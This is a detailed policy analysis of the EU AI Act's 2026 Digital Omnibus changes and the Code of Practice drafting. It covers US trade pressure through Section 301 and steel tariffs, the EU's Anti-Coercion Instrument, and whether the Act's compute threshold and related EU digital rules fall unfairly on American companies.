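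The amendment weakened only one duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI adequately. Under the new wording, they need only take measures to support that understanding. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore nearly right that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

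The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to supervise. The Office is now the only authority responsible for most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, including AI used in critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts.

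For these systems, the AI Office received powers beyond the four it has over models. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices during an inspection. If a company offers to change its conduct, the Office can make that promise legally binding. It can also penalize a company that refuses to cooperate by up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

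Many of the systems that the Omnibus moved to the AI Office are American, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was simply a concession to Washington. However, a large company may prefer one supervisor in Brussels to 27 national ones, and centralising enforcement was part of the Commission's plan to reduce the burden on business. The change also gave the Commission, which negotiates over tariffs, more decisions about American products.

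A national authority can ask the AI Office to take up a case if it has good reason to suspect that a system under the Office's supervision breaks the rules. Within four months, the Office must tell the authority whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, explain why. The Office could still decline for political reasons, but this requirement makes it harder to do so quietly.

### How far Washington influenced the delay

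The most direct evidence of American influence is a November 2025 *Financial Times* report, republished by The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). A senior EU official told the newspaper that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington over possible changes to the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. The article also described officials as wary of provoking retaliation from the White House. Their earlier fears that Trump might start a trade war or cut off intelligence and weapons for Ukraine had helped bring about that summer's provisional trade deal.

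The report is credible but vague. "Engaging" could mean negotiating over particular amendments or just explaining the Commission's plans, and the official named no change that the Americans had obtained. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) notes that the agency could not immediately verify the story. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) lists European technology groups alongside the Trump administration and large American companies as sources of pressure.

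The letter that the US Mission to the EU sent in April 2025 is best known for its objections to the draft Code of Practice. According to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a person familiar with the letter said that the Americans also wanted the EU to suspend the phased introduction of the entire AI Act unless it addressed their concerns. The Omnibus delivered part of that request 15 months later.

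However, the Commission had also been considering a delay for practical reasons. In June 2025 it said it was open to pausing the law if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). Most of those tools were late. This account explains why the delay covered high-risk systems, whose standards did not exist, but not the duties on general-purpose models, for which a Code of Practice had been available since July 2025.

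The details of the law also fit European demands better than American ones. Besides postponing the high-risk rules, the Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law. That change matters to Europe's many industrial manufacturers, but it seems unlikely to have been a White House priority. American companies, which also sell high-risk systems, gain from the delay too, but the leading AI developers had much more to gain from postponing the rules on general-purpose models.

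European industry and the US government both wanted a pause in the duties that most concern American developers, and the executives' letter of July 2025 had asked for one. Their combined pressure was not enough to postpone those duties. Because both wanted the same thing, the outcome doesn't show which of them had more influence on the Commission.

Comparing the draft reported in November 2025 with the final law gives a similar impression. In the draft, the Commission considered giving existing generative AI systems an extra year to comply and postponing fines under the transparency rules until August 2027. The final law is stricter on this point, which is important to chatbot developers, and gives existing systems four more months to label their output. It is more lenient than the draft on the high-risk rules, which are important to a wide range of European companies. The draft proposed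 a one-year grace period for companies that broke these rules, while the final law delays them by 16 months for systems in sensitive areas.

American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to propose changes, or led it to propose them sooner. Officials worried about a trade war have an extra reason to listen when their own companies complain. But the high-risk delay would probably have happened without Trump, given the missing standards, the unprepared national authorities and the campaign by European industry. The delay also needed approval from Parliament and the member states. Critics accused the Commission of "a massive rollback" over the proposals (Rankin, 2025, *European Commission accused of ‘massive rollback’ of digital protections*). They can reasonably argue that the changes were unwise, but the changes went through the same democratic process that Šefčovič cites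 in defence of the original law.

### Changes between drafts of the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives stronger grounds for suspecting American influence, though perhaps more from companies than from the government. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

Fortune compared the first three drafts. In the first, the experts treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk that providers of the most powerful models had to assess. In the second, they replaced it with large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. Both drafts also covered large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, published in March 2025, risks to democracy and to rights such as non-discrimination appeared only on a list for "potential consideration",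 so providers could choose whether to assess them.

Benifei and other current and former legislators who had worked on the AI Act objected in a letter to Virkkunen, arguing that the Act makes assessing these risks compulsory and that a voluntary code cannot narrow a law. Benifei said that pressure from the United States might have contributed to the change. The timing is consistent with that, because the experts finished the second draft in December 2024 and the third after Trump had taken office and Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris. But the US Mission's letter cannot have caused the change, since the Mission sent it after the third draft was out.

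Lobbying by companies is better documented. In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The group and its German counterpart LobbyControl also found that model developers had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies took part, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Civil society groups, publishers and smaller companies were mostly limited to voting with emojis on questions and comments in an online tool, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). Regnier, the Commission spokesman, denied any "structural favouring" and said every participant had the same opportunities.

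Some extra contact with developers is defensible, because they know how their models work and have to carry out the measures. But the workshops also gave developers a better chance than their critics had to argue for weaker wording in the Code. It remains unclear how much that access shaped the third draft.

Legislators partly reversed the weakening of the text. Benifei expected improvements after meeting the AI Office in March 2025, and the experts then included risks to fundamental rights and to society in the process signatories use to identify systemic risks. Every signatory to the safety chapter must also assess four specific risks, which include harmful manipulation but not discrimination. The final text is therefore still weaker on discrimination than the first two drafts.

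The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Kroet reported in May that an official had attributed the missed deadline to requests for a longer consultation. The US government had by then asked for changes, but the delay did not postpone the duties themselves. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) criticizes the final text, which suggests that American technology companies did not get everything they wanted.

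## How AI and other digital rules became tied to trade disputes

The letter that the US Mission sent to Brussels in April 2025 carried no penalty, but the US government has repeatedly offered to lower tariffs if the EU eased its digital rules, or threatened to raise them if it did not. Almost all of these offers and threats have concerned the DMA, the DSA and national taxes on digital services. On 24 July 2026, nine days before the Commission gained its powers over AI models, President Trump announced a trade investigation into European fines on American companies. By early December his administration did not appear to have formally opened it, and no official had published a scope that included the AI Act.

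### How a Section 301 investigation works

Trump invoked Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative act against foreign government practices that harm American commerce, including trade in services. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) describes the procedure.

Anyone with an interest in the matter, such as a company that objects to a foreign law, can petition USTR for an investigation, and USTR then has 45 days to decide whether to open one. USTR can also start an investigation without a petition. Either way, it must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A petition does not guarantee an investigation. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* page lists a petition about Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang, but the Congressional Research Service does not count it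 among the six investigations that USTR has opened since 2025.

When USTR opens a case, it must request consultations with the foreign government. It also invites written comments and holds a hearing, and a committee of officials from several agencies makes recommendations. In March 2026, for example, USTR opened cases against 16 economies, including the EU, over "structural excess capacity", meaning the ability to make more manufactured goods than their markets need. It received more than 1,070 comments, heard nearly 140 witnesses over four days in May and met EU officials the following week, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

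USTR then decides whether the practice meets one of two legal tests. If it violates a trade agreement, or is "unjustifiable" and burdens US commerce, USTR must respond. If it is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens US commerce, USTR may respond. The second test is much easier to meet, because a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international rule if USTR considers it unfair. A case against the AI Act would probably rely on this test. USTR could act without the agreement of a court or international panel, although importers could sue afterwards.

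The law gives USTR 12 months to reach a finding in most cases of this kind. If it decides to respond, it can impose tariffs or other import restrictions, suspend trade concessions, or make a binding agreement in which the foreign government ends the practice or compensates the United States. It can also charge fees on foreign services or restrict them. USTR must invite comments on its proposed response. The measures expire after four years unless someone asks for them to continue and USTR reviews the case.

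US retaliation for an EU fine on a search engine could reduce sales for an unrelated business, such as a French winemaker. TrendForce, a market research firm, notes in *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) that the United States could answer a decision about digital platforms with tariffs on physical goods. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant quoted in Feng's *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (2026), expects most of the damage to fall on European exporters that have little to do with technology.

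The EU would risk more by making a binding promise about how it applies its digital rules than by making a vague political one. If a government breaks a binding agreement, US law treats the breach as a violation of a trade agreement, and the US Trade Representative must respond.

### Why Section 301 became the main tariff law

In 2025, Trump imposed his broadest tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act by declaring a national emergency, without an investigation or a hearing. The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down on 20 February 2026 (Wiley Rein, *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations*, 2026) in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (EY, 2026).

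The administration replaced them with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. According to JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), the US Court of International Trade declared the tariff unlawful in May. It expired on 24 July.

Section 301 was an attractive replacement because it sets no maximum tariff rate and its measures can last for years. Trump had also used it in 2018 to impose tariffs on about $370 billion of imports from China, which his successor kept. In March 2026, USTR opened the excess-capacity cases and a second set against 60 economies, which it accused of failing to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce such a ban. Both sets include the EU. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations* (2026) describes them as an attempt to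 rebuild the tariffs that the court had struck down, and notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the tariffs to return to "their old rate".

The results so far support that reading. The forced-labour tariffs of 10% to 12.5% took effect the day the temporary tariff expired. The excess-capacity cases took longer, but on 25 November 2026 USTR (2026) found the practices of 14 economies unreasonable and proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods. *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (Feng, 2026) notes that this matches the ceiling Trump and von der Leyen agreed in July 2025. The proposed rate includes normal import duties and other Section 301 tariffs, so the new measure would add only 2 percentage points for a product already subject to a 3% normal duty and a 10% forced-labour tariff.

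Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called the findings absurd and accused Trump of evading the court's ruling. His complaint is understandable, but neither case is about digital rules. USTR bases the proposed EU tariff partly on manufacturing's share of the economy, which is about 16% in Europe and no more than 10% in the United States, and on the effects on the car, chemical and pharmaceutical industries. The EU would probably have faced this proposal even if it had never fined an American technology company.

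The change of law also slowed Trump down. Before February 2026, he could threaten a tariff and impose it within days. Under Section 301, he needs a notice, a hearing and a finding that can survive a lawsuit. The forced-labour case, the fastest of the recent broad cases, took more than four months from notice to tariff. At the same pace, a case on digital rules that opened in mid-December 2026 would lead to tariffs in late April 2027.

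### The 2025 trade deal and the offer on steel

Trump and von der Leyen reached a trade deal at Trump's Turnberry golf resort in Scotland in July 2025. In a joint statement published on 21 August, the US and the EU committed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make companies that send a lot of internet traffic pay telecoms operators to carry it. Both sides also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

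The statement does not mention the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act, and does not define "unjustified". US officials could therefore argue that the EU had promised to change its digital laws, and EU officials could reply that those laws were justified and so not covered. In December 2025, Greer said that the agreement contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). His description goes further than the published wording.

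On 25 August 2025, four days after the statement, Trump threatened "substantial" extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, digital services laws or digital markets regulations he considered discriminatory. He did not name the EU, but two of the three categories closely match the names of its laws. He also threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips to those countries. He did not list rules on AI models, but a chip embargo could have harmed European AI more than any tariff, because AI developers everywhere depend heavily on American-designed chips.

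Trump threatened a Section 301 case in September after the Commission fined Google over its advertising business, The Hill reported. More than a year later, USTR had not opened one. His announcement in July 2026 was at least the second of its kind.

Lutnick made the offer on steel and aluminium on 24 November 2025, when he and Greer met EU trade ministers in Brussels. In its own account, the US Department of Commerce confirmed that lower tariffs depended on a "balanced approach" to digital regulation. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, rejected the offer the same day, according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

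This is the clearest evidence that Washington has tied the two subjects together, because a member of Trump's cabinet made the offer in public and the department then repeated it. Steel was a convenient choice because the August statement had left the 50% tariff in place, with only a promise to consider quotas that would let in some European metal at lower rates. The tariff also rests on a separate national security law, so the Supreme Court's later decision did not remove it.

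The Americans were less clear about what they wanted in return. European Newsroom's *US puts the screws to EU over tariffs* reports that Greer complained in Brussels about the DMA "and similar legislation". Lutnick did not publish a list of changes. The offer was therefore hard to accept, even for a European minister who cared more about steel than about platform regulation, because nobody could say how far the EU would have to ease its rules.

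In December, the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X under the DSA. USTR responded on 16 December by naming European companies it could retaliate against, including SAP, Siemens, DHL, Spotify and Mistral AI. It said these firms had operated freely in the United States for decades while the EU harassed their American counterparts. USTR warned that if the EU did not change course, American law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services.

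By listing Mistral, USTR showed that it was prepared to put an AI developer's access to the American market at risk in a dispute about laws other than the AI Act. USTR was complaining about the treatment of American service companies in general, and it did not accuse Mistral of anything. Mistral was also an odd target for a campaign against European regulation, since five months earlier it had signed the letter asking the Commission to pause the AI Act. No Section 301 case against European services has followed.

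### From talks to threats in 2026

In April 2026, Greer said that the United States was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). On 22 April, he told a House committee that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from the EU, South Korea and Australia, The Korea Times (2026) reported. The newspaper correctly added that his office was conducting Section 301 investigations into all three, but these were the broad cases that USTR had opened in March, not cases about digital rules, so readers could easily have thought the link between digital rules and the investigations was more formal than it was.

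ITIF supported the talks but prepared an alternative in case they failed. Its June report set out the reasons for a Section 301 case and what the case could contain. The report was specifically about the DMA, so if the White House had adopted the proposal as written, the investigation would not have covered the AI Act.

Since 2019, France has charged a 3% tax on the French revenue of large digital companies, including Google, Amazon and Apple. On 15 June, just before a G7 summit, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped the tax, according to Feng. On 26 June, he extended the threat to all imports from EU countries that were planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. These taxes are national, so the Commission could not have withdrawn them, and they are unrelated to how a company trains or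 tests an AI model.

Relations otherwise seemed to be improving. The European Parliament had approved the trade deal about a month before the July threat (Argus Media, *US levels new tariff threat against EU*, 2026). But *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July that members of Congress were urging Trump to investigate the DMA and the DSA under Section 301.

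Two days later, the Commission announced the DMA fine on Google. Greer replied the same day that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). Besides the fine, he criticised two recent DMA decisions on Google's Android operating system and search engine, calling them "de facto forced technology transfer". He also complained about a state-backed loan to Airbus, but did not mention the AI Act.

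On 24 July, Trump said the United States would immediately start a Section 301 investigation into the EU's practice of "ROBBING" American companies. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow "at the earliest possible moment", according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. His post, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump launches trade investigation into EU after $1 billion fine on Google*, listed fines on Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google.

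### Whether USTR opened the investigation

The investigation had not begun, at least in the legal sense, although the Washington Examiner's headline suggests it had. TrendForce pointed out three days later that USTR still had to publish a notice and define the scope of the case, and that the public record consisted mainly of Trump's announcement and criticism from American officials.

The best later evidence is the Congressional Research Service's summary of Section 301, updated on 2 November 2026. Its table, credited to USTR, lists the six investigations that the second Trump administration had opened, none of which is about European digital rules or fines. If USTR had opened a case in July, as Trump promised, it would almost certainly be in the table. No notice of a case seems to have appeared in the month after the update either.

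USTR can open a case quickly when it wants to. In June 2026, it opened one against Germany, which it accuses of paying too little for innovative medicines. USTR (2026) announced that it had requested consultations with the German government, set a deadline of 10 August for comments and scheduled a hearing for 22 September. It has taken none of these steps since the announcement about European fines.

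The United States has several trade measures against the EU or its members at different stages, and only two are explicitly linked to digital rules.

| Measure | What it is about | Position in early December 2026 | Link to digital rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and aluminium tariffs | National security | In force at 50% | US officials have offered relief in return for easier rules |
| Forced-labour case | Import bans on goods made with forced labour | Tariffs of at least 10% since July | None |
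| Excess-capacity case | Manufacturing and exports | 15% proposed, with a hearing on 25 January 2027 | None |
| German medicines case | Prices paid for drugs | Under investigation | None |
| Investigation announced on 24 July | Fines on American technology companies | No known formal opening | Direct |

Because there is no notice, the investigation has no official scope, and it is not yet clear whether it covers the AI Act. Trump described a practice of fining American companies, which could include future fines under the AI Act. USTR could instead limit the case to the DMA, as ITIF recommended, or to the DMA and the DSA, as the members of Congress asked.

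No US official has publicly explained the delay. One possibility is that the threat was more useful to Washington than an investigation, since a formal case could end the DMA talks and start a legal fight. On the day of Trump's announcement, two small businesses sued over the forced-labour tariffs, arguing that the government was misusing Section 301 to replace the tariffs it had lost. Opening an aggressive new case under the same law while judges considered that argument would have carried some risk. USTR's small staff also had investigations of dozens of economies to finish.

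During Trump's first term, USTR investigated digital services taxes in 11 jurisdictions, including several in Europe, and found that some discriminated against American companies. It suspended the resulting tariffs to allow international tax negotiations, from which the United States withdrew in 2025. Transport Topics notes that Trump could revive one of those cases instead of starting a new investigation. But a finding about a French tax is a weak legal basis for retaliating against a Commission decision about a search engine, and a weaker one if the decision is about an AI model.

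In October 2026, the US renewed its warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The Commission passed the message on to member states and declined to comment to Politico. The US can apply this pressure without notice, a hearing or a finding, because the tariff already exists and the administration only has to leave it in place. As of 1 December, the tariff was still 50% and Trump was threatening new ones, according to Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026).

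The October message was also more specific than Lutnick's offer a year earlier, because it concerned enforcement of one named law, which was not the AI Act.

### How much of the dispute concerns AI models

None of the tariff threats and offers from August 2025 to October 2026 is known to have named the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The US government has complained about those rules elsewhere, in its letter about the Code of Practice and in its annual reports on trade barriers.

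AI comes into the dispute through the DMA. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings on how Google should let rival AI assistants use Android features available to its own Gemini, and on whether chatbot developers should have access to Google's search data. These proceedings probably led to the two decisions that Greer attacked in July. The decisions matter to the AI industry and could even benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. But they concern competition, not whether a model is dangerous or how its developer tested it, so a concession on them would leave every duty in the AI Act unchanged.

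Greer could call the Commission's power to inspect a model's weights "forced technology transfer", even though the Commission would not pass them to a competitor.

USTR could also easily add the AI Act to a broader case. Its investigation of Brazil, opened in July 2025, covered digital trade and electronic payments along with ethanol, illegal deforestation and other subjects. It ended a year later with a 25% tariff on Brazilian goods, subject to exemptions. A notice about the EU could likewise cover "digital regulation" and list the AI Act alongside the DMA. An American developer could also file its own petition, though a company that expects years of dialogue with the AI Office might prefer to leave this to a trade association.

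A fine is the most likely trigger for a US trade threat, since the Section 301 threats of September 2025 and July 2026 and USTR's list of companies each followed a fine. But Trump has also threatened tariffs over taxes that governments were only planning, so he does not always wait for a final decision.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is a regulation that took effect in December 2023, after China blocked Lithuanian exports in a dispute over Taiwan. It applies when a country uses, or threatens to use, a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or abandon a particular act, and the measure interferes with the EU's or the member state's legitimate sovereign choices. The EU can therefore invoke the regulation over a threatened tariff before the tariff is imposed.

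The Commission first examines the facts, normally within four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm this, usually within another eight weeks. The Council decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more governments that together represent over 35% of the population can block the decision, but no single government can veto it.

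The Commission then asks the other country to stop and tries to negotiate. If that fails, it can propose countermeasures, and a committee of national officials votes on them. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the harm, but they can go well beyond tariffs. The EU can exclude companies from public contracts, restrict trade in services, limit investment and suspend some intellectual property rights. The power to restrict services matters in a dispute with the United States, which sells more services to the EU than it buys. European tariffs on American goods would have little effect on Google and OpenAI, but restrictions on services might affect them substantially.

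Trump's threat of 24 July fits the definition closely, because he objected to a particular EU decision, predicted its reversal and threatened a tariff. The steel offer is harder to classify because the United States had imposed the tariff for a different stated reason and was offering to reduce it, which US officials could call ordinary bargaining. But keeping a 50% tariff to obtain softer enforcement of a European law could also meet the definition. The forced-labour and excess-capacity cases fit less well because their stated targets are other policies, even if Lange is right that Trump's real aim is to extract concessions.

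The EU is not known to have used the instrument against any country. Von der Leyen said in July 2025 that it was for extraordinary situations and that the EU was not yet in one. The EU came closer to using it in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat within days. In July, Ireland's ambassador in Washington responded to the threat over the Google fine by expressing hope for dialogue. In November, a Commission spokesman rejected the premise of the excess-capacity findings and promised to study them.

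The EU is cautious partly because it depends on the United States for its security, including support for Ukraine. Its member governments also have different interests. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, so a trade war over services could cost it more than most. The procedure is also slow, since its first two stages alone can take about six months. By then, Trump may have carried out, dropped or replaced his threat.

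A US tariff threat to stop a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would fit the definition of coercion as well as the threat over Google did. The Commission would then have to judge whether the United States was coercing it over its own decision. It would also need the votes of governments that may care more about their exports than about the AI Act, some of which had wanted to pause the law.

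## Whether the rules fall unfairly on American companies

Both sides accept that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies from every country, but they disagree about whether that makes the rules fair. Šefčovič argues that a law that treats all companies in the single market alike cannot discriminate. Greer and his allies reply that legislators can write a neutral rule knowing that mostly American companies will have to follow it.

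Trade law addresses both open (*de jure*) discrimination and discrimination only in effect (*de facto*). A law that reserved government cloud contracts for European-owned companies would be *de jure* discrimination. A law covering every company above a certain size would be *de facto* discrimination if nearly all companies of that size were foreign.

### How trade law treats a neutral rule

The World Trade Organization's treaty on services, known as GATS, requires "national treatment", which means treating foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic suppliers of similar services. A WTO member owes this only in the sectors it has listed, and can attach conditions. Where the duty applies, a rule that treats all suppliers identically can still breach it by tilting competition towards domestic ones. According to IATP's *MFN and the GATS*, the WTO's Appellate Body also held, in a dispute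 over bananas, that a related promise not to favour one foreign country over another rules out discrimination in a measure's effect as well as in its wording.

To win a WTO case, the United States would therefore have to show that the AI Act's rules shift competition towards comparable European developers, not just count the American companies affected. The Commission could not defeat that claim just by pointing out that the Act covers everyone.

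The WTO also has an agreement on technical barriers to trade, which requires rules for goods to be no more restrictive than necessary. It matters more for AI in machinery or medical devices than for a model that customers use over the internet. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), a law journal article, compares the AI Act with both treaties and finds potential for conflict. However, it examines the Act's bans on certain AI systems, so it lends little support to a complaint about model providers' duties. A WTO case might never reach a final ruling, because the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has heard no appeals since 2019.

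Under Section 301, USTR could act against the AI Act without showing that the Act discriminates, because the test in the U.S. Code (2024) is "unreasonable or discriminatory". A claim of discrimination would raise much the same issue as a WTO case, since a practice counts as discriminatory if it denies national treatment.

One of the Act's duties, appointing an authorised representative, applies only to foreign providers, but it is a small burden for a company that can afford to train a leading model. A draft EU cybersecurity certification scheme is a much better example of open discrimination, and the Act's rules on models contain nothing like its local-presence requirements. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, argues that those requirements amount to a quota of zero for foreign suppliers and probably break the EU's GATS commitments.

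### Who is above the threshold

A stronger complaint concerns the threshold of 10^25 operations, which largely determines who has the heaviest duties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI, identified 33 models that had probably crossed that threshold by mid-2025. They divide by the developer's home country as follows.

| Country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
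| United States | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Inflection, NVIDIA | 26 |
| China | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Huawei | 4 |
| France | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

Seven of the 12 developers are American, as Nagrath also found, and they produced 79% of the models. These figures are estimates, since many developers do not publish how much computing they use. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, and it lists another 22 models that might exceed the threshold. It estimates that one of Mistral's models is 10% above the threshold and the other is at about twice the threshold, both with low precision.

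The list is also more than a year old. More recent data show a similar geographic distribution of computing but don't include a new count of companies. Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models. Some of these models may not be on the EU market, so the Commission's own list would be better evidence. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish one (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act*).

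The count shows that the strictest duties fall mainly on American developers. It can't show that those developers fare worse than similar European ones, because the United States produces far more models. In 2024, according to Nagrath's Stanford figures, the United States produced 40 notable models and Europe produced three. Both Mistral models on Epoch AI's list came out that year, as did about 11 of the American ones. On those figures, a notable European model was more likely than an American one to cross the threshold, although three models are far too few to establish a rate.

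The history of the threshold supports the critics somewhat more. When EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the models known to exceed it were all American. But Mistral crossed it within three months. France, Germany and Italy had also tried that autumn to exempt such models from binding rules, partly to protect their own developers, so they evidently did not think the law would affect only Americans.

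Computing power may also be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the threshold departs from technological neutrality and may soon no longer reflect risk. A developer that builds a capable model with less computing can stay below it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no model on Epoch AI's list, prompted EU policymakers in 2025 to consider changing the threshold, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. This gives some support to Nagrath's worry about Chinese competition. The Commission could address that worry by using other criteria to classify models below the threshold, as the Act allows.

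Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so when MLex reported on this in 2026. Raising the threshold to 10^26 might not help the EU's case, because it would exclude every French, Chinese and Saudi model on the 2025 list and leave only American ones. American companies might welcome the lighter regulation, but the rules would appear even more targeted at them.

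### How much of ITIF's argument applies to AI

In its June 2026 report on the DMA, ITIF made the most detailed case that EU rules discriminate against American companies. Five of the seven companies that the DMA regulates as "gatekeepers" are American, and they run 21 of the 23 services it covers. The other two gatekeepers are China's ByteDance and Europe's Booking.com. To qualify, a company must have earned at least €7.5 billion a year in the EU for three consecutive years, or be worth at least €75 billion. It must also run a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU.

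ITIF argues that lawmakers chose these numbers to catch American companies. Its best evidence is a 2021 remark by Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the DMA. Schwab said the law should focus on "the top five" companies and not include a European one just to "appease the U.S." ITIF adds that Spotify and SAP may dominate their own markets but are too small overall to qualify. It concludes that the DMA discriminates by design, despite its neutral wording.

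Schwab's remark is awkward for the EU, but one legislator's view does not settle what the Commission, Parliament and 27 governments intended. Schwab could also have meant that the law should start with the companies that caused the most concern. ITIF's point about Spotify and SAP is more persuasive, because these European companies might have similar power over their customers and escape similar rules.

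That part of the argument is hard to apply to AI models. Mistral, the nearest European equivalent of OpenAI or Anthropic, also appears to be above the threshold. The threshold is based on the computing used to train a model, not the size of the company. That measure is imperfect, but it has some connection to what a model can do, and Epoch AI considers it a useful proxy for capabilities. ITIF's objection to fines based on worldwide revenue does apply, since the AI Act sets its maximum fine in the same way.

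ITIF prefers the British approach to digital markets, where the regulator must show that a company has "substantial and entrenched market power" before imposing duties on it. A similar approach to AI would test each model's capabilities before deciding which duties apply. That might be fairer than counting the operations used to train a model, but it would give officials more discretion, which American critics also oppose.

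### What the cost estimates measure

The size of the burden matters legally as well as in public debate, because when Section 301 requires USTR to respond, the response must match the burden in value.

The largest widely quoted estimate comes from CCIA, whose members include several of the companies affected. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025) puts the annual cost of EU digital rules at up to $97.6 billion. Compliance accounts for only $2.2 billion of that, lost revenue for $32.9 billion, and possible fines for $62.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of the total.

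The figure for fines, $62.5 billion, equals $12.5 billion for each of five companies, the top of the range in CCIA's *Costs to U.S. Companies from EU Digital Regulation*. That is about nine times the $6.7 billion that, by ITIF's count, the EU fined American technology companies in 2024. CCIA also offers a "conservative" total of $38.9 billion. It is misleading to add a worst case for every company to money that companies have already spent, although the risk of a large fine is a real cost to a business.

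Large estimates of fines are easy to produce because anyone can multiply a company's worldwide revenue by the legal maximum percentage, without considering whether the company has broken the law or how the Commission sets fines.

Other estimates assume a change in prices. CSIS's *Implications of the EU Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act* reports that US companies could face more than $97 billion in new costs if American digital services charged them 5% more because of EU rules. The calculation implies that those companies spend about $1.9 trillion on digital services. If prices rose by 1% instead, the cost would be about $19 billion, and it would be zero if American providers did not pass on their European costs. The similarity to CCIA's $97.6 billion is a coincidence, since that figure covers the technology companies themselves rather than their customers.

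CCIA also funded that research, as Suominen discloses in *Implications of the European Union's Digital Regulations*. Another trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, commissioned Oxford Economics' *Exploring the economic impact of regulation in digital markets* (2025). Industry funding makes apparent agreement between studies less convincing, though it does not make a study wrong. ITIF describes CCIA's revenue estimates as consistent with "other findings" that the DMA could cost Europe's service economy up to €114 billion, but the same consultancy, LAMA Economic Research, worked on both.

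The Commission's forecast of DMA compliance costs was much too low. It expected all gatekeepers together to spend about €10 million a year, or less than €2 million each, according to *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (Barczentewicz, 2025). Amazon has said that its costs were several orders of magnitude higher. Meta reported nearly 600,000 hours of engineering work over two years. At an illustrative €100 an hour, that would be €30 million a year, 15 times the Commission's per-company forecast but well below industry estimates of about $200 million for each American gatekeeper.

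Meta said that more than 11,000 employees had worked on compliance, but that comes to only about 55 hours each. Google's claim is harder to dismiss. It said it assigned some 3,000 people to work full-time for two years on a single DMA provision, which would be roughly 20 times Meta's reported total hours. Either Google faced a far bigger task or the two companies counted differently.

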